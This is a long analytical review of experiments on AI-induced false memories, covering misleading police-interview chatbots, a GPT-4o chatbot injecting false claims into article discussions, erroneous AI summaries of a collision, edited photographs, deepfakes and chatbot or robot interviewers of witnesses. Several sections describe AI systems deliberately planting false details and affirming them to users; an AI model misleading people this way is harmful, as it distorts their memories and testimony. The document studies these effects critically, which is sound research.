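On the day of the film, the generative chatbot group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group. After a week it had 1.8 times as many, and this was the only difference between groups that was still statistically significant. The generative chatbot group no longer differed significantly from the survey group (p = 0.15) or the pre-scripted chatbot group (p = 0.10). The extra errors from the chat format had disappeared, but the difference between the two chatbots was still 8.4 points, close to the original 9.6. The effect of feedback may therefore well have lasted, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

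The control group's errors probably increased partly because of the test itself. On the first day, everyone in this group had to say whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car or noticed a tattoo. A week later those details may have seemed familiar, and some people may have mistaken this familiarity for a memory of the film. Forgetting could also have increased errors by making people less sure that a detail was absent. A fifth group that saw the film and took its only test a week later would help separate these explanations.

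Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than those from surveys, since false memories increased significantly over time only in the survey and control groups. But the chatbot group's constant average does not show that individual memories were stable, because some people may have dropped a false detail while others picked one up. Even if nobody in that group changed their mind, the results could be explained by the chatbot misleading people quickly and the survey more slowly.

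### How many people the chatbot misled

The 50 people in the generative chatbot group each answered five critical questions, and 91 of their 250 answers (36.4%) counted as false memories, compared with 27 of 250 in the control group. The paper correctly describes the 36.4% as a share of responses, as does the MIT Media Lab's summary of the research, but the paper also wrongly describes it as a share of users.

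At least 36 of the 50 chatbot users (72%) must have been wrong about one or more of the five details, because the 91 false answers could not otherwise have the published average and standard deviation. The same calculation gives 14 to 21 people (28% to 42%) in the control group, which had no interview.

### The problem with the confidence scores

Chan and colleagues also report that people who talked to the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, with average scores of 1.02 and 0.475. They measured confidence as the number of points a rating was above 4, so any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1. The control group's average of 0.475 must therefore include zeros from answers that were not false memories.

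The standard errors support this, because they imply that the control group's average was calculated from about 44 people. No more than 21 people in that group had a false memory, so more than half of the scores must have been zero.

The confidence score therefore partly measures how common false memories were. Suppose that in two groups of ten people, everyone with a false memory rates it 6, which gives a confidence score of 2, and everyone else scores zero. If three people in the first group and six in the second have a false memory, the average scores are 0.6 and 1.2. Confidence appears twice as high in the second group, although everyone with a false memory was equally sure of it.

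Something like this may explain the whole difference. If the averages include everyone who had a false memory and count everyone else as zero, people with a false memory had an average confidence of roughly 1.0 to 1.5 in the control group and 1.0 to 1.4 in the generative chatbot group. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the chatbot may still have made people more confident, but the published averages do not show it. Anyone with the raw ratings could check by leaving out the zeros. The result after a week, when the averages were 1.12 and 0.68, has the same problem.

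### Did people remember the details or go along with them?

Some participants may have reported a tattoo because a police chatbot had told them the records mentioned one. Participants took the test only a few minutes after the interview, and they gave a rating without being asked whether they could picture the detail or where they had learned about it. The questions were about what people had seen, which should have discouraged those who merely believed the chatbot from reporting a tattoo. But a person who trusts the records might conclude that they must have seen the tattoo.

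In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) replicated the traffic-sign experiment using a car accident made with the video game Grand Theft Auto and statements supposedly written by other witnesses. They got the usual result, then repeated the procedure with four answer options instead of two and let people bet points on their answers according to their confidence. The misinformation effect was smaller but did not disappear. They concluded that people's wish to give the expected answer explains some of the effect but not all of it.

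The same is probably true of the chatbot experiment. The one-week test is the best evidence against compliance as a full explanation. By then the chatbot was gone and people were filling in an ordinary survey, but the rate in the generative chatbot group had not fallen. If people had only been humouring the chatbot, many should have gone back to what they remembered. But they may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, or still believed what the chatbot had told them about the records. A chatbot study could easily include Wiechert and colleagues' betting test.

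### False claims in a conversation about an article

In the robbery experiment, the chatbot followed an interview format with fixed questions. The same team then tested a more ordinary conversation. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that inserted false information. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each person read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. Participants then did a short unrelated task before the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 36, with 12 readers of each article in every group.

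One group did nothing further with the article. Two groups read an AI-generated summary of it, which was honest for one group and mixed false claims with true ones for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one and misleading with the other. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article, ten about real points and five about false ones. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and rated their confidence.

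The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* describes an exchange in which a user discussing shoplifting mentioned regulation. The misleading chatbot brought up rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, and asked what the user thought about balancing security and privacy. As with the robber's tattoo, the false claim was background to a question about something else. To answer, the user had to think about surveillance, but did not have to decide whether the claim was true or whether it came from the article.

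People who talked to the misleading chatbot recalled more false points and fewer true ones than any other group. According to the blog post, their rate of false memories was 2.92 times that of people who only read the article. This ratio is close to the one in the robbery experiment, but what it means for users depends heavily on the baseline. An increase from 5% to about 15% and one from 20% to about 58% would both give 2.92.

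In the robbery experiment, every chatbot asked misleading questions, so the results could not show whether talking to a chatbot about an event is harmful in itself. This experiment also included an honest chatbot. People who discussed the article with it had fewer false memories than those who talked to the misleading one, so the false information, and not just the conversation, contributed to false memories.

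### Whether conversation is worse than reading

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that a misleading chatbot causes more false memories than a misleading summary. They also write that the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small and could have been due to chance. Both statements can be true if the average was higher but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

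A fair comparison between chatting and reading would give both groups the same false claims equally often. Hedrih's account of the design does not mention such matching, which would be difficult to achieve. A summary is the same length for everyone, and its reader may see each false claim once. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user says, so one person might see a claim three times and another not at all. The chatbot can also spend several sentences on a claim that takes half a line in a summary. If people in the chatbot group received more false information, that alone could explain why they remembered more of it.

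Researchers could solve this by giving each person in a comparison group the transcript of someone else's conversation. These people would read the same false claims in the same words without taking part. If the people who had chatted still made more errors, something about taking part would be responsible, such as having to form an opinion on a false premise. Until someone runs this comparison, the experiment shows that one misleading chatbot did more harm than one misleading summary, but it doesn't show that conversation is the more dangerous format.

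The test also measured a different kind of error from the one in the robbery experiment. People were asked whether a point came from the article, so a wrong "yes" meant they confused the article with the chatbot's comments on it. This is a failure of source monitoring, but it can also be a reasonable inference. Someone who has just discussed an article with a knowledgeable chatbot may assume that the chatbot was drawing on the article and that they had overlooked the point. Researchers could test how much of the effect depends on that assumption by telling people beforehand that the chatbot might bring in outside information.

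Hedrih adds that participants had no personal stake in the articles and took the test immediately. They also had only one article to rely on, whereas people normally learn about an issue from several sources and can look up a claim that matters to them. Other sources might correct the chatbot, but a week's delay might make it harder to remember which source said what. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect would be larger or smaller in everyday life.

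### Confidence in true memories

The experiments had different results on whether a misleading chatbot also makes people doubt what they remember correctly. In the robbery experiment, average confidence in true memories ranged from 2.14 to 2.28 out of 3 across the four groups, and the differences were not significant either then or a week later. In the article experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their true memories than people in the honest groups.

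The choice of comparison group may explain part of this. An honest summary or conversation repeats what the article said, which probably makes people more confident about it. The misleading chatbot used some of the conversation for false claims, so its users probably got less repetition. They could have ended up less confident than the honest groups even if the false claims didn't weaken their true memories. A comparison with people who only read the article would be more informative, since they had no repetition.

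The chatbots also treated correct answers differently. In the robbery experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to tell users that their correct answers fitted the evidence, which may have offset any doubts that the false details raised. The chatbot in the article experiment had no list of answers to confirm. If this explanation is right, an interviewer chatbot would damage confidence in true memories if it confirmed only false ones. Users also have little reason to suspect a chatbot's false statements when it is right about most things.

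The experiments also used different materials. People may find it easier to remember a scene they watched than a list of facts from an article about drug development. The experiments differ in so many ways that neither result should count as a general finding about chatbots.

### Replications and newer models

As of December 2026, no other research team appears to have published a replication of either experiment. There also seems to be no published reanalysis or detailed critique, although the researchers have made data from both experiments available. Pat Pataranutaporn, Samantha Chan, Pattie Maes and Elizabeth Loftus worked on both, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. The basic finding is still credible, because misleading questions and written misinformation have distorted memory in many experiments by other teams using other materials. There is much less evidence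 that generated feedback adds to the effect, or that conversation distorts memory more than reading does.

There also appear to be no published tests of this kind with models released in 2025 or 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, and it isn't obvious whether newer models would produce more false memories or fewer. A newer model might write more convincing feedback and keep better track of what a user is unsure about. But it might also refuse to mislead a witness, or add a correction that weakens the suggestion. An experiment would therefore have to report how often the model followed its instructions as well as how many false memories resulted.

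*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later experiment, but it addresses a different question. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store and, fifteen minutes later, wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot. The other 15 used a version that the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. It might ask what colour a vehicle was, for example, but not whether the vehicle was red.

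An hour later, both groups averaged 24.2 on a 50-question memory test. This doesn't show that the chatbot was harmless, because the researchers planted no false details and had no comparison group without GPT-4. With so few participants, even a fairly large difference between the versions could have gone unnoticed.

Zhou and colleagues found that people who used the ordinary chatbot judged the intruder more harshly (p = 0.043). This was the only one of four measures of how people interpreted the event that differed between the groups, so it may be a chance result. Among people who used the protocol version, those who felt they had a clear grasp of the event tended to score higher on the memory test. Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, feeling this way was not linked to memory scores, but those who did were more likely to rate the chatbot's output as accurate. This difference deserves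 a larger study.

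## Experiments with AI summaries, images and video

A misleading chatbot introduces a false detail and discusses it with the user. In several other experiments, people only read a text or looked at pictures, and no chatbot answered, praised or argued with them. These experiments can show whether AI content distorts memory without dialogue.

### How two models summarised a collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first examined what kinds of errors AI summaries contain. They used two 25-second clips made with Grand Theft Auto, which Wiechert and colleagues also used in their replication. In both clips, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

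The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words of factual, neutral description without speculation, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Each summary contained between 7 and 21 errors.

| Problem | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Left out the collision | 95% |
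| Got a minor detail wrong | 90% |
| Got a central detail wrong | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the clip | 60% |

The average summary left out 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance. In one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road. Others added pedestrians or vehicles, or described intentions that nobody could have inferred from the clip.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often AI summaries go wrong in general, because the two clips are nearly identical and the models in effect summarised one event 20 times. If something about the animation makes the collision hard for a model to detect, the model will probably miss it every time. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single prompt and a small number of summaries limits what they can conclude. Still, the task was simple and the instructions were clear, and 19 summaries left out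 the main event.

### What a wrong summary did to memory

The researchers then tested whether an error in a summary would affect people who had seen the event themselves. They recruited US adults through Prolific. Of the 360 who started, 331 completed both sessions and 328 also passed the attention checks, according to Ruslan Khusainov's Russian-language article *Faulty AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (2026).

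In the first session, participants watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it, then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Among participants whose summary named the right sign, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one.

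Participants generally remembered the clip. They answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly, and 96.6% of them knew that the accident had happened in daylight, a detail the summary did not mention.

Neither model had made the error about the sign on its own. The researchers took one of the better ChatGPT summaries, removed sentences about details that differed between the clips, and inserted wording from other AI outputs. This made the accurate and misleading versions match closely except for the sign, so the researchers could attribute the difference in memory to that error.

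But the edited error is unlike the most common ones in the audit. Many summaries did get central details wrong, which partly supports SmarterArticles' argument that this difference matters less than it seems because errors of this kind are routine. However, the most striking failure was leaving out the collision, and the experiment did not test omissions. Someone who watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if the summary left out the collision, but could more easily miss a wrong road sign. The omission may be more dangerous for a supervisor or lawyer who reads the summary without having seen the video.

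The gap of 38.8 percentage points also overstates the harm. The accurate summary reminded people of the right answer just before the test, so that group probably did better than people who read nothing about the sign would have. If we assume that the same share of people in both groups answered according to the summary, and that everyone else relied on their memory of the clip, the published results imply that 39% followed the summary and the rest were right 73% of the time. On these assumptions, a summary that didn't mention the sign would have led to about 73% correct answers. The wrong summary would then have lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and the accurate one would have raised it by about 10.

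With roughly 160 people in the group, 44.8% is not reliably different from 50%, although SmarterArticles describes it as worse than a coin toss. The test also doesn't show whether people could picture the wrong sign. Some may have had no clear memory of the sign after a day or two and trusted the summary, which would be sensible, since it was right about most other things.

The timing probably made the effect stronger. According to SmarterArticles, misleading information in the 1978 traffic-sign experiments harmed memory more when people received it just before the test than right after the event. Sim and colleagues gave people the summary a day or two after the clip and tested them immediately afterwards. The study doesn't show whether the error would still affect answers a week later.

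### Why saying that an AI wrote it didn't help

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, though all the summaries were based on the same ChatGPT text. Among people whose summary named the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written it answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant link between the effect and people's trust in AI or how often they used chatbots.

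Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing an AI wrote the text gave people no protection. The experiment was too small to show that. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each of these two percentages comes from about 80 people, and the true effect of the label could range from 12 points of harm to 18 points of benefit.

A larger study is consistent with this, although it measured reasoning instead of memory. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human.

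Source monitoring offers one explanation for why such a label might do little. During the test, a witness who thinks of a yield sign has to work out whether it came from the clip or the summary, and the label only tells them who wrote the summary. The label could still help earlier, if it made people read more suspiciously and compare each sentence with what they had seen, but in this experiment it apparently had little or no such effect.

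### Police reports

Police officers in several US states already use software that drafts reports from body-camera audio, according to SmarterArticles. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues tested the effects of errors in such a report in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident* (2026). The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, the next day, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information worsened participants' memory of the incident and changed how they judged it.

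Some participants also watched body-camera footage, one of two safeguards the researchers tested. The rest only read about the incident, so they had to work out which of two texts a detail came from. That is probably harder than working out whether they read a detail or saw it. The result may therefore apply better to a prosecutor who reads several documents than to an officer who was at the scene.

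Reports written by people can have a similar effect on memory of video. CREST's *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news* describes a study in which participants watched body-camera footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton and read the officer's report, which contained many factual errors. Their answers to questions about the incident often matched the report. AI's larger effect could therefore come from changing how many errors reports contain and how many people read them, rather than from writing the reports itself.

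### Edited photographs and AI video

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), the MIT team behind the chatbot experiments (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues) showed 200 US adults 24 photographs, including holiday views, a wedding and politicians shaking hands. Participants looked through them for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw a second set, which differed between four groups of 50.

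One group saw the original photographs again. Another saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the 24 photographs with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. The edits included changing a woman's expression, removing melting ice and adding a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second videos that an AI video generator had made from the original or the edited photographs.

Everyone then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They saw the photograph with the relevant part covered, chose "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory and "unsure" as a separate category.

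| Second set | Wrong answers about the 12 photographs | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs (control) | 18.9% | – |
| AI videos of original photographs | 23.7% | 1.25 times |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 2.05 times |

Editing the photographs had a larger effect than turning them into videos. Editing added 12.5 points when people saw still images and 15 points when they saw videos. Turning the photographs into videos added 4.8 points for originals and 7.3 points for edited ones.

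The evidence is mixed for the paper's conclusion that video amplifies the effect of editing. The paper does not list the 7.3-point increase in wrong answers among its significant differences. People who saw the videos were also unsure slightly more often, so correct answers fell by more, from 53.9% to 43.8%, and that drop was significant. Video seems to have made memory of the originals less accurate, but it is less clear that it created additional false memories.

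The control group also saw the originals twice, while people shown edited photographs saw the original version of the altered details only once. Less practice may therefore explain some of their additional errors, as in the road sign study. Researchers could estimate how many by adding a group that saw the originals once and then went straight to the test.

People were more confident in their false memories after seeing edited pictures. Average confidence was 1.1 times as high as in the control group for edited photographs and 1.19 times as high for videos made from them, a much smaller increase than the one in the number of errors. The increase in confidence may also reflect a change in the kind of error. The control group had never seen an altered picture, so its wrong answers came from guessing or poor memory. In the other groups, some people had good reason to feel confident, because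 they were remembering a smile they really had seen, but in the second picture.

A person who reads a false statement about a yield sign has to imagine the sign, but an edited photograph gives the viewer a real visual memory of the false detail, which the viewer then attributes to the wrong picture.

The researchers told participants that they would see "filtered" versions of the pictures and give feedback on the filter, and every picture in the second set was labelled as AI-enhanced. The false details still affected their answers. Since all four groups saw the label, the experiment can't show whether it reduced errors. The label also didn't specify what had changed, and many people probably expect an "enhanced" photograph to have better colours rather than added objects such as an army vehicle.

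Changes to people produced the most false memories. In the group that saw videos of edited photographs, 45.3% of answers about these changes were wrong. Changes to the surroundings, such as the time of day, produced the largest increase over the control group, at 2.2 times. The study used only 12 edited photographs, so either result could depend on one or two that were particularly hard to remember.

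### Deepfakes of films and news

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording in which AI has replaced a person's face or voice with someone else's. People often worry that deepfakes will distort memory more than other false information because they look so real. In their paper *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) tested this with film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* starring Will Smith and *The Shining* starring Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie.

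The 436 participants thought the survey was about their opinions of recent remakes. Each person read short descriptions of four real remakes and two fake ones, and also watched clips for three of the six. The clips of the fake remakes were deepfakes that hobbyists had posted online.

On average, 49% of responses to the fake remakes counted as false memories, and many people remembered a fake remake as better than the original. Adding a deepfake clip to the description made no difference.

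The 49% is hard to interpret because the definition of a false memory was very broad. The researchers counted anyone who said they had seen the whole remake, seen clips or trailers of it, or only heard of it. They left out people who were unsure. But participants had just read about the film in the survey, and some had just watched a clip of it, so a person who answered "I've seen clips" could have been telling the truth. This problem should have inflated the figure for deepfakes more than for text, so it can't easily explain why deepfakes produced no more false memories than text did.

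Murphy and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that had a similar result with invented news stories. Participants saw the stories as text, text with a photograph, or deepfakes. Many reported false memories after a deepfake, and they rated deepfakes as highly convincing. But deepfakes did not reliably produce more false memories than the simpler formats.

How convincing a video seems is therefore a poor guide to its effect on memory. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of deepfake experiments, describes two studies in which people rated false messages as more vivid and credible when they came as deepfakes than as text, with or without a photograph. Those ratings don't measure whether people later remembered the event as real. In the mega-analysis of implantation studies, doctored photographs gave no advantage in implanting false memories either.

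Fake video may influence people more when it shows an event they were present for. In a 2010 experiment by Wade and colleagues, which Murphy and colleagues also describe, participants did a gambling task with another person. Some later watched a doctored video of this person cheating, while others only heard that such a video existed. Those who watched it were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. They had been in the room, so they could easily confuse the footage with what they had seen. They may also have signed without remembering any cheating, because the video seemed to prove that it had happened.

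The evidence that deepfakes are no worse than text comes from studies of films and news stories. People would normally know about these only through the media, so they had no scene from their own lives to confuse with the video. The clips were also made with the tools of several years ago. These findings therefore don't support conclusions about an altered video of a wedding that the viewer attended.

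### Forgetting which ideas came from an AI

People can also misremember an AI system's contribution even when it has told them nothing false. For *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas and develop them into texts, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say which ideas and texts they had produced with AI.

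Participants were worse at identifying the source of material when AI had been involved. They had the most difficulty when they had used AI for either the idea or the writing but not both, for example when they had thought of an idea themselves and written it up with the chatbot's help. They were also overconfident in their answers.

This is a failure of source monitoring without any misinformation. Under a broad definition, it also produces false memories, because people remember working out an idea alone when a chatbot supplied it. Mixed work is probably the hardest to attribute correctly because it leaves traces of both sources. People remember the effort they put into the idea, which may make the whole text feel like their own.

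The result matters for anyone who writes a witness statement with a chatbot's help, although the study did not involve witnesses. Suppose a witness remembers a man running from a shop, and the chatbot writes that he "fled in panic". A week later, she may remember the panic as something she noticed herself. Rereading the statement might not help her spot the addition, because most of the statement did come from her.

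### Comparing these effects with those of a conversation

People can clearly pick up false details from AI content without discussing them with a chatbot. It is much harder to tell how large the effect is compared with that of a conversation. The published results look as if one could rank them:

| Misleading material | Comparison group | Wrong answers, comparison group | Wrong answers, misled group | Difference | Ratio |
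|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbot (Chan and colleagues) | No interview | 10.8% | 36.4% | 25.6 points | 3.4 |
| Summary with the wrong sign (Sim and colleagues) | Summary with the right sign | 16.4% | 55.2% | 38.8 points | 3.4 |
| Edited photographs (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Originals shown again | 18.9% | 31.4% | 12.5 points | 1.7 |
| AI videos of edited photographs (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Originals shown again | 18.9% | 38.7% | 19.8 points | 2.0 |

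The effects of one wrong sentence in a summary and a whole interview with a misleading chatbot can't be reliably compared, because the tests treated uncertainty differently. The sentence did more harm when measured by the difference in points, and the same amount when measured by the ratio. But a person with no idea which sign was in the clip had to choose one, and would be wrong half the time. An equally uncertain person could choose the midpoint of the scale in the robbery experiment or answer "unsure" in the photograph experiment, and neither answer counted as a false memory.

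The comparison groups also differed. Chan and colleagues' group got no help with the answers, while the other two saw the correct information a second time, which made the misleading material look worse by comparison. People talked to the police chatbot and saw the edited photographs within minutes of the original material, but they read the summary a day or two after the clip, so their memory of the sign had more time to fade.

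Some of the false details were easier to accept than others. A junction normally has a sign, and a yield sign fits there as well as a stop sign. A tattoo or a knife adds something to the scene, so a person who saw neither has to believe they overlooked it. Sim and colleagues also tested only one false detail, so their result depends heavily on how memorable that sign was.

Comparisons within a single experiment avoid most of these problems, but there are few of them. In the robbery experiment, an ordinary online form produced less than half of the chatbot's effect. Hedrih reports that in the article experiment, only the misleading chatbot, not the misleading summary, had a clear effect. The large effect of a single wrong road sign in the accident summary makes it hard to conclude from this that text generally does little harm without a conversation. The article summary added new claims and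 people took the test almost immediately, whereas the accident summary replaced a detail that people had seen at least a day earlier. Those differences could matter as much as whether people talked to a chatbot.

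## Chatbots compared with human interviewers

Nobody yet knows whether a chatbot is more suggestive than a person who asks the same questions. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared a human interviewer with a chatbot using the same misleading script on adults. In neutral interviews, which were not designed to mislead, chatbots and human interviewers led to broadly similar numbers of errors. In studies that compared humans with robots that supplied false details, the robots misled people about as much as humans did, or less.

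### Interviews with children

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a short video of a man and a child in a room. The video included photography and physical contact, which were harmless but could also occur in an abuse case. ChatGPT, running the old GPT-3.5 model, questioned 40 of the children. Untrained university students each questioned one of the other 38. ChatGPT and the students received nearly identical written guidelines, which told them to use open questions.

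An assistant typed each child's answers into ChatGPT and read its next question aloud. Of the children whose answers counted, 61% thought a person had made up the questions.

| | ChatGPT | Untrained people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per interview | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| Closed questions ("Did he wear a hat?") | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Directive questions ("What did they photograph?") | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Open questions ("Tell me about his hat") | 0.2% | 3.1% |
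| Several questions at once | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Repeated questions | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| Different correct details per child | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| False details per child | 2.05 | 3.45 |

ChatGPT asked a single open question in 40 interviews, despite its instructions. The children still gave it about as many different correct details as they gave the students, in half as many questions. They also gave it fewer false details (p = 0.043), but mainly because it asked less. Dividing the averages gives 0.19 false details per question for ChatGPT and 0.15 for the students, and Sun and colleagues found no significant difference per question. (They also give lower averages for false details, 1.73 and 2.84, which point the same way.)

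The study provides little evidence about suggestion. Neither kind of interviewer was trying to mislead, and the researchers had no separate category for questions that introduce a detail the child hasn't mentioned. "Did he wear a hat?" counted as a closed question whether or not the child had already described a hat. The table therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT or the students suggested more false details.

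GPT-3.5 is also a poor guide to what later models can do. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, researchers gave models and people excerpts from interviews with children and asked them to write the next question. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4 used more open invitations than either psychologists or novices, and fewer questions that offered the child a choice of answers. Llama-2 did not always beat the humans.

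*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) separates rapport-building from memory questioning, which Sun and colleagues had not done. In one experiment, either a language model or a person produced the rapport questions, the friendly talk before the main interview. All the children then answered the same memory questions. Those who had talked with the model said more, gave more detailed answers and later recalled the event more accurately, although the children liked both interviewers equally.

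In the other experiment, the rapport questions were the same for everyone, and either the model or a trained interviewer came up with the memory questions. The model asked fewer questions and used fewer open prompts than the trained interviewers. Each of its questions drew out more correct details, but the children also made more errors about central details, which matter most in an abuse investigation. *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), from HEUNI, a crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, sensibly concludes that such tools should support trained interviewers and not replace them.

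Having a person rather than an animated avatar present the questions made no significant difference in either experiment. The wording of neutral questions may therefore matter more than who seems to be asking them.

### A chatbot that takes an early statement

The best comparison in adults is a study of ChatCharlie, a chatbot that asks witnesses prepared questions soon after an event. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third gave a first account to ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a person, and a third gave none. A week later, the same human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

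The first accounts were much alike. People gave ChatCharlie 37.0 correct details on average and the human interviewer 39.5. They made 3.9 and 4.7 errors, and neither difference was significant. The results a week later were:

| Early interview | Correct details | Errors | Invented details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| A person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
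| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

An error here means getting a real detail from the film wrong, such as calling a brown jacket black, while an invented detail is one that was not in the film.

Dando and Adam write that early interviews with either ChatCharlie or a person reduced invented details, but in their published averages, the group interviewed by a person invented the most. The labels in the text are probably mixed up, because the p-values fit the averages and not the text. The two groups they describe as similar (p = 0.635) should be ChatCharlie and no interview, whose averages differ by only 0.14, and the two significant differences match the gaps between each of those groups and the group interviewed by a person.

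If so, an early interview with a person led to more invented details than one with the chatbot, but fewer errors. Inventions and errors together came to 7.4 false details after ChatCharlie and 6.0 after a human interviewer, out of about 60 details in all. The difference is small and doesn't clearly favour either.

The human interviewers did affect confidence. People who talked to a person recalled no more than ChatCharlie users, but right after the first account they rated their confidence in it at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for ChatCharlie users. A week later, they were the least confident group. Dando and Adam suspect that the friendly opening of the human interview made people overconfident. ChatCharlie had no such opening, and because it was pre-scripted, it didn't comment on answers. A generative chatbot that praises its users could well inflate confidence in the same way.

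### When a robot supplies the false detail

Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, came closest to the missing experiment. They showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime, and then either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO interviewed them. Half the interviews contained false information. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013) describes the procedure in more detail. In the slides, a man stole money and a calculator while pretending to fix a chair, and the misleading questions mentioned objects that did not appear. A hidden human operated the robot. The human and robot interviewers used the same script, and the researchers told the humans to be as robotic as possible.

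False details from human interviewers lowered recall accuracy by 40% compared with a neutral interview, while the same details from a robot had no detectable effect. The effect was 0.83 standard deviations for the human interviewers and about 0.10 (calculated from the published t-value) for the robot.

Each of these comparisons rests on about 48 people, so the robot's true effect could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. A rough test of whether the robot's effect differs from the humans' gives p = 0.08. The robot probably misled people less than the humans did, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

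Results were similar for children. False details from a human interviewer damaged their memory of an event, but those from a robot did not. Both interviewers were supposed to follow the NICHD protocol, a widely used set of rules for keeping suggestion out of interviews with children. In *Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers*, Buchanan (2017) examined the interviews to find out why the protocol hadn't protected the children from the human. The human asked more questions than the robot, gave more affirmation and used more encouraging gestures and expressions. The human also brought in outside knowledge, which the protocol forbids.

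So the two interviews were meant to follow the same rules but differed in practice. Buchanan argues that the robot did less harm because it could not respond spontaneously and put less social pressure on the children. If that is right, the result is little reassurance about generative chatbots, which respond to what people say and often praise them for it. In this respect, the chatbot in the robbery experiment was more like Buchanan's human interviewer than like the robot.

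By contrast, *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) concluded that a social robot was as powerful as a human in spreading false memories. In two experiments with 120 people in total, the robot sometimes gave participants wrong information about words before a recognition test. Participants took up 77% of those words as false memories. This figure is a share of the suggested words, not of people. It also includes any words that people would have wrongly recognised without the robot, so it overstates the robot's influence by that amount.

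The procedure comes from research on memory conformity, in which people adopt errors from someone else who is remembering the same event. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which witnesses took on details from a fellow witness, and notes that witnesses to real crimes are quite likely to talk to each other. Trusting a fellow witness makes sense, because they may have had a better view. A chatbot saw nothing, but a user may trust it similarly if it seems to have the police file or other people's statements, both of which the chatbot in the robbery experiment referred to.

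One robot may have misled people when the other did not because robots exert less social pressure than humans, but people rely on them just as much when unsure of their memory. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which 60 adults judged which lines were the same length, some of them after hearing unanimous wrong answers. Adults often went along with three human peers but not with three NAO robots. The lines were in plain view, so anyone who went along was yielding to pressure, not misremembering. A neutral word from a list is much easier to forget, and someone who isn't sure whether "lamp" was on it has a reason to rely on any partner, human or not, even without pressure. Nobody has tested this explanation.

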